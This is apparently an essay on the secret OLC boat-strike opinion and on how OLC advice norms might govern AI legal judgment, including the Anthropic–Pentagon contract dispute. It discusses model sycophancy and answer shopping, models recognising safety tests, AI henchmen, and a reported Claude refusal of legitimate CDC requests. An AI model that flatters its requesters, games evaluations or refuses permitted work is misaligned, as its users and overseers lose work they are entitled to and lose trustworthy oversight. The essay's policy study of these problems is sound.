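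### The opinion on the boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs, and later extended the attacks to the eastern Pacific. By the end of September 2026, it had killed at least 234 people in 70 strikes, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*. The Office gave the legal justification for the attacks in a secret opinion.

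According to Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), President Trump authorized force against certain criminal groups on July 25, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the strikes on August 5, and the Office's opinion is dated September 5, three days after the first attack. Watzel says that the Office gave its advice before the President's decision, at a meeting with White House and agency lawyers several weeks before the opinion was final. The Office's rules allow it to write up earlier advice. But by the time one of its deputies signed the full reasoning, the military had already killed people relying on that advice, and it would have been very awkward for the Office to change its mind.

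Outsiders know the contents of the roughly 40-page opinion only from officials' remarks and press reports. The American Civil Liberties Union, which is suing for the opinion, says in *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* that the Office reportedly treats the strikes as lawful acts in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Office also reportedly concludes that the people who carry them out are immune from prosecution. The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025) reported that the opinion also argues that the lawful target is the cargo, not the crew.

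If that report is accurate, the argument needs a strong defense. The law of war lets a military attack some objects even though people nearby may die, but lawyers would want to know why a shipment of drugs counts as a military target and how the Office weighed the deaths of everyone on board. The opinion may contain good answers, but without the text, critics can only attack a summary, and the administration can reply that they haven't read the opinion.

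The reported immunity makes the secrecy worse, because a service member who relies on the opinion risks having a future prosecutor or court reject it. Watzel says the government has strictly controlled access to the opinion, so a sailor ordered to fire may have to trust it without being allowed to read it.

The administration let members of Congress and their staff see the opinion in mid-November 2025, and one senator called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU. On November 24, Democratic senators on the Armed Services Committee asked the administration to declassify and publish it, The Cipher Brief reported. Letting legislators read a secret opinion is better than showing it to nobody, but they can't easily explain to voters what is wrong with it or get outside experts to check its reasoning.

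The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights had requested the opinion under FOIA in October 2025 and sued in December. They argued that the Defense Department had adopted it as working law, and pointed to officials' public statements, including the acting Attorney General's testimony to the Senate in July 2026. The Justice Department (2026) replied that the acting Attorney General had only answered a senator's question, and that even final legal advice is one of many inputs into a decision to use force.

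On September 30, 2026, Engelmayer found that the Defense Department had treated the opinion as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes" (ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). He therefore rejected the claims that it was just confidential legal advice or part of a deliberation. The two sides had also moved closer on the exemptions that protect classified information, and those concessions could in theory have allowed the release of a redacted version (Kalmbacher, *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo*, 2026).

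The government's one remaining claim was the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice that the President or his close advisers ask for when he is making a decision. Unlike the privilege for internal deliberations, it isn't limited to discussions before a decision. Engelmayer held that it might protect the whole opinion, but that the government could lose the privilege by circulating the opinion beyond the President's inner circle. He ordered the government to tell him privately who had seen it, when and why.

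The government objected that sharing a document within the executive branch can never forfeit the privilege, and that a judge should not ask about such sharing. On October 27, Engelmayer called both arguments baseless and gave the government fourteen days to say who had accessed the document, according to Diario Libre's *Un juez de EE. UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026). He noted that if access had been as limited as the government claimed, this information would win the government the case. The government filed a second declaration by Watzel on November 10. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reported that the judge was still considering the privilege in early December. The opinion remained secret at that time.

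The outcome matters beyond the boats because the privilege depends on who asked for the advice. If the Defense Department had requested this opinion, the finding about working law might have been enough to require the release of at least part of it. But lawyers in the White House Counsel's office requested it, so the military can apply it for a year and the public may still have no right to read it. Future administrations could start sending their most controversial questions through the White House. The Justice Department has already claimed the same privilege for a memorandum, reportedly written by the Attorney General rather than the Office, on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar.

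The government's handling of another military opinion weakens its argument for withholding every page. On December 23, 2025, the Office approved the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the President of Venezuela. American forces seized him on January 3. Ten days later the administration gave lawmakers the classified opinion and published a redacted version, according to *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn’t constrained by US or international law* (Bertrand and Cohen, 2026). That opinion also advised the White House on a planned use of force and relied on classified facts.

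The published memo let people check the facts it relied on as well as its legal reasoning. The Independent's *US releases legal memo citing justifications for Maduro’s capture* quotes the Office's lawyers saying they were "told to assume" that as many as 200 armed guards protected Maduro. They had also been assured that nobody planned to occupy Venezuela. Publication let Just Security point out that the Office had set out the arguments but left the President to decide whether the operation was constitutional.

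The opinion on the Maduro operation came out after the operation was over, but the boat strikes continue, so the government has a better reason to hide how it chooses their targets. That is a reason to withhold the facts and methods in the boat strike opinion, but not obviously a reason to withhold its argument that the President may order the killings.

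## Using the advice norms as rules for AI legal judgment

Bradbury and Barron wrote their memoranda for human lawyers, but AI systems now answer legal questions too. Most of these are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained", according to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026). *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes "simulated judgments", in which a model helps write a court's opinion and a human judge stays responsible for the decision.

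AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, raise a harder problem. If the Labor Department tells an agent to send the department's database to the contractor, the agent may do so within seconds, before any official has read a legal memorandum. An agent that is supposed to refuse illegal orders needs a way to decide which orders are illegal.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should serve the people who instruct them but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do the people instructing them more harm than good.

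Their main worry is that the penalties that restrain human officials don't work on software. They imagine a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine as punishment, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the civil rights statute covers only a "person" and the state itself may be immune. A would-be dictator also needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, whereas AI agents acting as his henchmen wouldn't.

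O'Keefe and colleagues don't insist on perfect obedience to every law. They care much more about preventing murder than jaywalking, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want the government to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any government power.

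Later work treats this as part of a wider field called legal alignment. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) consider legal rules as limits on what AI systems do, and legal methods of interpretation as a guide for cases the rules don't clearly cover. They regard obeying the law as a minimum that other safety work has to build on. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) is more skeptical and warns that if nobody can verify compliance, the proposal may reward agents for appearing to follow the law.

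An agent could interpret an unclear law itself, using the statutes and cases, but it might reach a wildly unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties its decisions to an institution whose authority people already accept. But the prediction has to ignore some things that affect real cases. An agent shouldn't conclude that a plan is lawful because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence or talk the President into a pardon.

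Prediction also works badly for questions no court will ever decide, and O'Keefe and colleagues use the Office to make this point. They quote Trevor Morrison's 2010 study of the Office's precedents, which describes legal rules that are "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form". They mention the Office again when they ask whether a law requiring such agents would intrude on the President's power to interpret the law for the executive branch.

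The Office has spent decades answering questions that courts don't reach, so its norms for giving advice are an obvious place to look for guidance. Neither passage from O'Keefe and colleagues draws on those norms, so applying them to AI goes beyond their argument there. The resulting rules are proposals that still need testing.

### A best view when the answers vary

The Office gives its best view because officials will act on the answer and a court probably won't correct it. Both reasons apply to an AI agent, perhaps more strongly, since the agent may act on its own conclusion before anyone has read it.

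Requiring only a reasonable argument, the usual alternative, would restrain an AI system very little. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They had a model change the names and summarize the facts and each side's strongest arguments. They then asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win. They asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

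| Model | Questions on which its answers conflicted | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These figures somewhat overstate the models' inconsistency, because one odd answer in 20 was enough to count as a conflict and the cases were hard enough to divide experienced judges. Still, a legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight they gave to each argument. On questions like these, an agent that needed only a respectable argument could find one for whatever it was about to do.

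A consistent model can still be wrong. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on nearly nine in ten questions, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than random guessing would.

The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested OpenAI's o1, an early model that works through a problem at length before answering, and its answers conflicted on 14 of 50 questions. Models have since improved at legal reasoning. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. But a higher score doesn't show that a model would give the same answer each time it was asked a hard question.

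An AI system should therefore answer the question several times, rather than treat a single answer as its best view, and report any split. It should also estimate the total chance that the action is illegal by adding the probabilities of the readings that forbid it, as in the earlier example with chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. A split of 14 to 6 doesn't mean the majority answer has a 70% chance of being right, so someone would have to check these estimates against questions with known answers. If the system predicts court rulings, it should predict what a court would say if it reached the legal question. Otherwise, the system would rate a plan as more lawful just because nobody had standing to sue, which the 2004 Principles forbid.

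An agent also needs to know how much legal risk it may take. The Office's norms don't settle this, because an official decides what to do with the advice. A 30% chance of illegality might be acceptable for a minor paperwork rule but not for an air strike. Kolt and colleagues list the required level of assurance among the choices designers must make. It seems better for accountable people to set that level in advance than for each agent to choose its own.

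### Independence without a career to lose

An AI system can't hope for a judgeship or fear dismissal, so the usual reasons to doubt a government lawyer's independence don't apply. But developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kolt and colleagues list the resulting tendency to flatter or agree with users, called sycophancy, among the current failings of AI systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

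Requesters can also shop for an answer, and a model makes this easier. A President who wants a second opinion on a bombing campaign has to find another lawyer, but an official can ask a model the same question again. If the model concludes that a plan is lawful in 30% of its runs, an official who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.7^5), and can file that one and delete the rest.

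Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that private interests inherently shape language models. A company that sells a model to the government could train it to favor government power, much as a President can appoint lawyers who already share his views. This could happen without the company intending it if agencies kept buying the models that approved their proposals.

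Some evidence suggests that models can ignore things that sway human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an experiment first run on 31 US federal judges. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Legally irrelevant facts swayed the human judges more easily, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

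That is encouraging, but the experiment used one case and one older model, and a sympathetic defendant is very different from a user who wants a particular answer. Under the independence rule, an AI's legal conclusion shouldn't change with who is asking or what they hope to hear. To prevent answer shopping, the requester also shouldn't be able to choose the model, rewrite its standing instructions or discard unwelcome answers.

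### A test with opposing requesters

A researcher could test the main part of that rule by giving a model two versions of a question about whether the Labor Department may share its database. In one, a Labor official asks and says he hopes to go ahead. In the other, a Treasury official asks and says she hopes to stop him. The facts, the statute and the arguments on each side are the same in both.

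The researcher also needs a second statute, worded so that sharing is much harder to defend. This gives four combinations, and the researcher runs each 20 times in a fresh session. The table shows, for three invented models, how many of the 20 answers call the sharing lawful.

| Model | Permissive statute, Labor asks | Permissive statute, Treasury asks | Strict statute, Labor asks | Strict statute, Treasury asks |
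|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 19 | 11 | 12 | 3 |
| Z | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Model X does well because its answers depend heavily on the statute, and a difference of one answer in 20 could easily be chance. Model Y gives Labor eight or nine more approvals than Treasury on the same law, so its answers are probably tailored to what people want to hear.

Model Z treats both officials equally but is useless because it approves everything. Some real models come close to this. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language and found that some behaved like "stopped clocks", giving the same judgment in most scenarios. A test that varied only the requester would give such a model a perfect score.

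A single question proves little, so the researcher should use hundreds and average how far the model's answers shift toward what the requester wanted. The requests should look like ordinary work, because Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes recognize a safety test. Some requesters should also come from outside the government. Labor and Treasury both answer to the President, so a model that always favored presidential power could treat them alike. A person whose records are in the database would be a useful third requester.

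### The requester's facts and the other side's arguments

The Office's generalist lawyers rely on the requester for expertise and on other agencies for what the requester left out. A language model has usually been trained on more law than any generalist has read. However, it can't take account of what is in Labor's database unless someone supplies that information, and it may rely too readily on whatever it is given.

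*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models of the time often gave plausible answers to legal questions built on false premises. If an official asks which exception lets him share the data, a model might therefore name one even if the statute has none. Models have also been better at applying rules than at remembering them. O'Keefe and colleagues cite LegalBench results in which GPT-4, released in 2023, applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, while models recalled rules correctly only 59.2% of the time.

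An AI adviser should therefore work from the actual text of the statute and check the requester's claims about law and fact where it can. It should also read the opposing agency's submission before reaching a conclusion. If no agency objects, a separate run of the model can write the best case against the plan. But an invented opponent can't supply facts that only a real one would know, such as the errors that the Treasury knows are in some of the records.

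Hearing both sides won't necessarily produce a steady answer, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme included both sides' arguments in every question and still got unsteady answers. But it should make important omissions less likely. The Office excuses the White House from sending a legal analysis. There is no good reason to copy that exemption for AI, because a system that has learned to please people needs the opposing case most when its user is powerful.

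### A second reader that makes different mistakes

The Office has a second deputy check each draft with fresh eyes. Another copy of the same AI model also hasn't seen the earlier work, but it has the same training, so it will probably share the same gaps. Running the model again can reveal an unstable answer, but it is a poor way to find an error the model makes every time.

A different company's model is better, though less independent than it looks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each matched the courts in a little over half of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the two models would have agreed with each other about 50% of the time, but they agreed 79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training may be the cause, or that the summaries may have tilted the questions toward one side.

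*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a more recent study, supports the same conclusion. Three trained human examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The examiners and models agreed closely where the grading rules were complete. When the rules left a matter of interpretation open, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's. Only one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the minority reading, and not consistently.

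Grading exams differs from advising a government, and the majority reading may be the better one. But an official who polled all 26 models might think the question was settled even though a third of the human experts disagreed. The study also notes that choosing a model because its answers match a human panel's builds in the majority's reading.

So the second reader should be a different model, and it should answer the question before it sees the first model's conclusion. For serious decisions, a human lawyer should also read the draft. Agencies should choose second readers for their ability to find mistakes. They can test this by planting mistakes, for instance by removing the best opposing argument from a sound memorandum and seeing whether the reader notices. A second reader should catch gaps like the omission of the Property Clause from the Presidential Records Act opinion.

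### Concrete questions without the pressure

The Office prefers concrete questions because officials may stretch a broad answer to cover unforeseen facts. This reason applies equally to AI systems. An AI system also has less need to write general surveys, because it can answer thousands of specific questions cheaply.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes two judicial uses of ChatGPT that show the difference. Newsom asked about the ordinary meaning of a term, which assumes that the term has one correct meaning. Joshua Deahl, a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court, asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog shut in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. A reader can compare the answer Deahl received with everyday experience, and nobody has to decide what "harmful" means in every other case.

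AI can also help an agency avoid the pressure that comes with a specific plan. The Office's lawyers can't forget that the White House is waiting, but an agency can send the legal question to a separate copy of the model without the requester's name, the deadline or the political stakes. The copy would still get every legally relevant fact, such as what is in the database and what the contractor may do with it.

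The Office also wants to hear about a plan before the government carries it out. An agent should likewise check the law before it starts a task, and again if the facts change. If it first checks halfway through, the record of its earlier steps may bias it toward finishing, although none of the experiments described here measured that effect on legal answers.

Even a concrete question can be worded in several ways. *Prompting from the bench* found that every model it tested gave inconsistent judgments when the researchers varied the question. An AI system should therefore answer several neutral versions of the same question, and if the answer changes with the wording, a person should review the result before anyone acts on it.

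### Precedent and model updates

Following earlier opinions lets agencies plan and makes it harder for a new administration to get a different answer. A language model doesn't automatically have access to the answers it gave other users, so Labor and Treasury could ask the same model the same question and get opposite answers. AI legal judgment would need a shared record of past decisions. Kolt and colleagues describe research that is already building collections of earlier decisions to guide what AI systems do later.

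Posner and Saran's experiment suggests that models can give precedent a lot of weight, and they might give too much to a bad precedent. If an AI system made a mistake and then treated its own answer as authority, it could repeat the mistake thousands of times within months. The repetitions would add no evidence that the answer was right, just as a series of lawyers citing one old opinion adds very little evidence for it.

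An AI system can treat court decisions and opinions by accountable officials as precedent. It should use its own earlier answers only as a record that helps it treat similar cases alike. If it departs from an earlier answer, it should identify that answer and explain what changed.

A software update may be the greatest threat to consistency. When Barron replaced Bradbury's memorandum, lawyers could read the new version and see that the sources for constitutional questions had changed. A new version of a model could start to favor a statute's purpose over its literal text without anyone noticing. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues treat that choice of method as one designers have to make explicitly. An agency should run the old questions through a new version before adopting it, and have a lawyer review every answer that changed.

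Consistency has a drawback when one system makes many decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent reads a statute. They suggest sending disputes about these agents first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Whoever controls the record of precedents could have similar power, because editing one entry could change thousands of decisions.

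### Reasons that other people can check

Written and published reasons let others check the Office's work, and people affected by an AI system's decision have the same interest in checking that decision. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that people need to understand why an agent acted before they can contest its decision or work out who is responsible.

A language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost anything. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the expert found the reasoning sound whichever side won. A well-written memorandum from an AI system is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is right, or even that the stated reasons produced it. Human judges have a milder version of this problem, since their opinions often leave out part of how they reached a decision.

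Some researchers try to make the reasoning easier to inspect with argument graphs, which they have applied to American trade secret law and the rules on who owns a wild animal. The graphs break a legal argument into separate claims and show how each supports the conclusion, which lets a reader challenge one step without working through a whole essay. But a graph can also be a rationalization, so it helps to publish evidence about how the system behaves as well.

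For an important decision, the agency should keep and normally publish the exact question, the sources, the model version, the instructions and the result of every run, including those that reached the opposite conclusion. Outsiders could then ask the same model the same question, or change one fact and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with the lawyers who wrote an old opinion. This works only while the model remains available, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme warn that they can't guarantee others will reproduce their results, because companies keep changing their models.

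Some facts would still have to stay secret, and officials might still avoid asking a question if they expected the answer to become public. But AI advice should be easier to record than a telephone call to the Office, because an agency can automatically save every answer, including informal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI henchman's memory could be erasable, so someone other than the requester should keep the records.

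## Whether a government's AI should be bound by the Office's opinions

An AI agent that read the statute, heard both sides and gave consistent answers would still sometimes disagree with the Office. Suppose the Office has told the Labor Department that it may share its database with the contractor, but the department's agent concludes that the statute forbids sharing it. Someone has to decide beforehand which answer the agent will act on.

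The argument for making it follow the Office goes like this:

1. An agent working for a federal agency does work that an executive branch employee would otherwise do.
2. Executive branch employees have to follow the Office's opinions.
3. The reasons for this are that agencies need one answer and that an elected President should be accountable for it. Both reasons apply equally to AI.
4. So the agent should follow the Office's opinions too.

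Each premise is partly right, but together they justify a weaker rule than the conclusion suggests.

### What an agent shares with an employee

An AI agent can do the same task as an employee who releases records, but it has sworn no oath and can't lose its job or go to prison for breaking the law. Section 7 of Executive Order 14215, which makes the President's and the Attorney General's legal opinions controlling, applies to employees, so it covers an agent only through the official who uses the agent.

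An official decides what to photocopy, but if she tells an AI agent to clear out old messages, the agent may choose which ones to delete, and no human may ever compare them with what the Office approved. This difference weakens the argument, which some people would make, that software is a tool and so need only follow the opinions its user has to follow, just as nobody expects a photocopier to check whether the law allows a copy.

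Even a strong duty to follow the Office's opinions should cover only what an agent does, not what it reports. The Treasury's lawyers can follow an opinion while telling the Office that it is wrong, and an AI adviser should be able to do the same. If agencies set up their AI systems to repeat the Office's conclusions, they would lose an easy way to find mistakes like the missing Property Clause.

### How firmly opinions bind people

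Officials customarily follow the Office's opinions, but they can object, ask for reconsideration, step aside or resign, and a soldier has to refuse an obviously criminal order. An AI agent built to obey every opinion could do none of these things, so the opinions would constrain it more tightly than they constrain anyone now.

The difference matters most when one system works across many agencies. Suppose a plainly illegal program needs the cooperation of 200 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses or reports it is about 98% (1 − 0.98^200). If a single AI system that is equally likely to refuse does all the work, the chance is 2%.

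Real officials work under the same pressures and watch what their colleagues do, so 98% is too high. They can also comply quickly. On February 27, 2026, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using the AI company Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes agencies starting to comply that day. The court held in August that the ban was unlawful retaliation against a critic.

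Still, a person's refusal carries information that an AI agent's doesn't. When several senior officials prepared to resign over surveillance in 2004, President Bush knew how much they would be giving up, and he changed the program. An AI agent gives up nothing by refusing, so officials can more easily dismiss its refusal as a malfunction.

### One answer, and someone to vote out

The need for a single answer on what the law means is at least as strong for AI as for people. If Labor and the Treasury bought agents from different companies and each agent followed its own reading of the law, the agents could block each other over the database. Following the Office's opinions would settle such conflicts, but so would following any other shared authority.

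Accountability is a better reason to choose the Office. Voters who dislike an opinion can vote against the President's party at the next election, but they can't vote out an AI company. This argument assumes voters can learn what the opinion says, so it is much weaker for one like the boat strike opinion, which was still secret more than a year after the Office signed it.

The best objection to letting an agent act on its own legal view is also about accountability. The agent's view comes largely from its training, so its developer would gain influence over how the executive branch reads the law. Thayer (2026) made a related complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He argued that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when an AI company keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

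A developer's mistakes would also spread to every agency that used its system. In 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using a model built for the general public. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But agencies have no established way to make a developer reconsider its view of the law, whereas they can ask the Office to reconsider an opinion or appeal to the Attorney General.

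An AI agent would spread the Office's errors if it always obeyed the Office's opinions, and its developer's errors if it always followed its own view of the law. Both problems would be limited if the agent refused only when an action was clearly illegal. The developer would have little room to impose its own opinions, because well-trained models from rival companies should mostly agree about clear cases.

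### Four rules for a records agent

Suppose an AI agent manages staff records at the White House. On April 10, 2026, nine days after the Office declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, an aide tells the agent to delete some official text messages. White House policy doesn't require staff to keep them, because a memorandum already records the decision discussed in the messages. But the Act forbids the deletion unless the President first gets the Archivist's written views, and nobody has asked for them. The aide repeats the instruction after Judge Bates's injunction takes effect on May 26.

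The example is plausible. Foretek (2026) reports in *Judge Challenges DOJ On Trump Records Act Defiance* that on May 13 a government lawyer couldn't say whether the White House would follow the Act's requirements before disposing of records.

| Rule | April 10 | After May 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference to the Office | Deletes | Deletes, in violation of the injunction |
| Deference until a court rules otherwise | Deletes | Refuses |
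| Deference except where illegality is clear | Depends on how clear it has to be | Refuses |
| The agent's own best view | Refuses if it concludes that the Act is valid | Refuses |

Under full deference, the agent treats the opinion as the law until someone in the executive branch changes it. Because the Office hasn't withdrawn the opinion, the agent deletes the messages on both dates, and the staff responsible could face contempt proceedings for the second deletion. Even human employees don't owe the Office this much deference, since court decisions override its opinions. The rule would also let the White House decide whether its agents obeyed the courts.

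Deferring to the Office until a court rules otherwise is closest to the convention for people. But in this case the agent would delete messages for seven weeks before the injunction, and winning a lawsuit wouldn't bring them back. The rule also takes more legal judgment than it seems to. Bates ruled on May 20 but gave the White House until May 26 to comply, so the agent needs to know which date counts. It should stop on May 20, because a judge had found by then that the law probably protects the messages. An agent might also think a court had already ruled, because the Supreme Court upheld a similar law in 1977, although Bates didn't think that case settled the matter. And if an appeals court suspended the injunction, the agent might start deleting again.

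A larger drawback is that most questions put to the Office never reach a court, and for those this rule is the same as full deference.

If the agent defers except where illegality is clear, its decision on April 10 depends on whether it must be clear only that deleting the messages violates the Act, or also that the Act is valid. The deletion plainly violates the Act's text. The Office had just concluded that the Act was invalid, but Presidents had obeyed it for decades, and Christopher Fonzone, writing for Just Security, found essentially no scholarly or other commentary that questioned its constitutionality. The deletion is therefore very probably illegal, but less obviously so than an order to shoot prisoners, which any soldier should recognize as a crime.

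Suppose the agent estimates a 90% chance that the deletion is illegal. It will delete the messages if its designers require 99% before it refuses, but keep them if they require 80%. The designers also have to stop the agent from treating a signed opinion as proof that reasonable lawyers disagree, because then every case would look unclear and it would never refuse. The agent should instead check the opinion's reasoning for weaknesses like those in the records opinion, such as a conflict with a Supreme Court decision or a lack of supporting authority.

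An agent that acts on its own best view would probably refuse on April 10, because the writing about the Act was so one-sided. But a developer could train a model that finds the Office's argument convincing. After May 26 the agent should refuse even if it thinks the Act is invalid, because people subject to an injunction must obey it while it is in force, even if the judge was wrong.

The agent's own view looks like a good guide here because the Office's opinion was weak. It looks like a worse guide in the case of the prisoners the government sent home during the pandemic. After the Office reversed itself and let them stay home, an agent that still preferred the earlier reading could have acted on it and started arranging to return thousands of them to prison.

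None of the four rules accounts for how easily the agent could keep the messages. Storing them for a few months costs almost nothing, but deleting them can be permanent. It therefore seems best to let the agent defer except in clear cases, but to require less certainty for refusing an irreversible action that can safely wait. The agent would keep the messages, tell the aide why, and send the question to a lawyer. If the White House still wanted them deleted, an official could do it by hand and take responsibility. Similarly, by convention, an official who can't bring herself to carry out an opinion is supposed to step aside.

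The compromise works less well when waiting does harm. An agent that keeps someone in prison until a lawyer replies, or stops an air defense system from firing, may cause damage just as permanent as a deletion. The compromise also requires that people can still do the work by hand, which may stop being true as agencies give more of it to AI.

### Secret and unsigned opinions

Agencies are supposed to follow advice the Office gives by telephone or e-mail as well as its signed opinions. An AI agent can't safely rely on a user's report of such advice, because anyone could type that the Office has approved a plan. The aide who wants the text messages deleted could invent a call or misremember one. The agent should have to find the advice in a record that the Office controls, which should include the question, the facts and the name of the lawyer who answered.

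Statements by the President are even harder to handle, because Executive Order 14215 doesn't define what counts as his opinion on a question of law. In February 2026, agencies acted within hours on a social media post in which he called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". The post was clearly an order, but it contained no legal analysis an AI agent could have applied to a new case.

Under a rule that only signed opinions count, an agent would have had no opinion to rely on for the first boat strike, which came three days before the Office signed its opinion on the strikes.

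A genuine, signed opinion can also be secret. An AI system on a classified network could read the whole text, unlike a sailor who has to take the opinion on trust, but outside lawyers would not have been able to check it for mistakes. An agent could reasonably follow a secret opinion about a routine matter, but a person should decide before it relies on one to kill someone or to go against the plain words of a statute. The agent should also check that the facts match those the opinion assumed. The Office's approval of the operation against Maduro assumed that nobody planned to occupy Venezuela, so it wouldn't cover an occupation.

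### "Any lawful use"

The US government doesn't appear to have adopted any of these rules for its AI systems, and has mainly tried to settle the matter through contracts. In an AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it, also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a critical commentary on the strategy, argues that the contract language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government.

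Hegseth's memorandum doesn't name anyone who decides what is lawful. In a speech three days later, quoted by LexBlog, he said the Department would use AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department". The Department's lawyers will usually interpret those laws, and the Office can overrule them. So inside the executive branch, "any lawful use" comes close to meaning any use the government's lawyers approve, unless a court disagrees. A company that signs a contract allowing "any lawful use" may think it has agreed only to uses that a judge would find lawful.

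### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic refused the new term. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department was already using Claude under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 it told Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous killing reliably. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

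Anthropic's two restrictions therefore applied whether or not a use was lawful. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, complained that the company's terms would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law". He also said Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception. But the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't shut the model down.

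Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and Hegseth and Trump announced the ban. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes that let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

The first court to issue a final ruling sided mostly with Anthropic. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside one designation because the statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Anthropic wasn't one. She added that the Department was free to choose another AI company. The government would probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

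On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation 2–1. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute behind this designation is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. He also found that the Department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, nearly the opposite of Lin's finding. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to cover only subversive or deceptive conduct.

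Katsas's reasoning seems to apply to AI agents that refuse illegal orders, since a developer would have to train them to refuse some tasks, though neither ruling was about such agents. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes him describing the Department's fear that Claude might not perform functions the Department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". If the Department's own judgment is decisive, it could treat a legal refusal as a supply chain risk whenever its lawyers thought the task was lawful. A developer could reduce that danger by writing the grounds for refusal into the contract, but the Department would have to agree to them.

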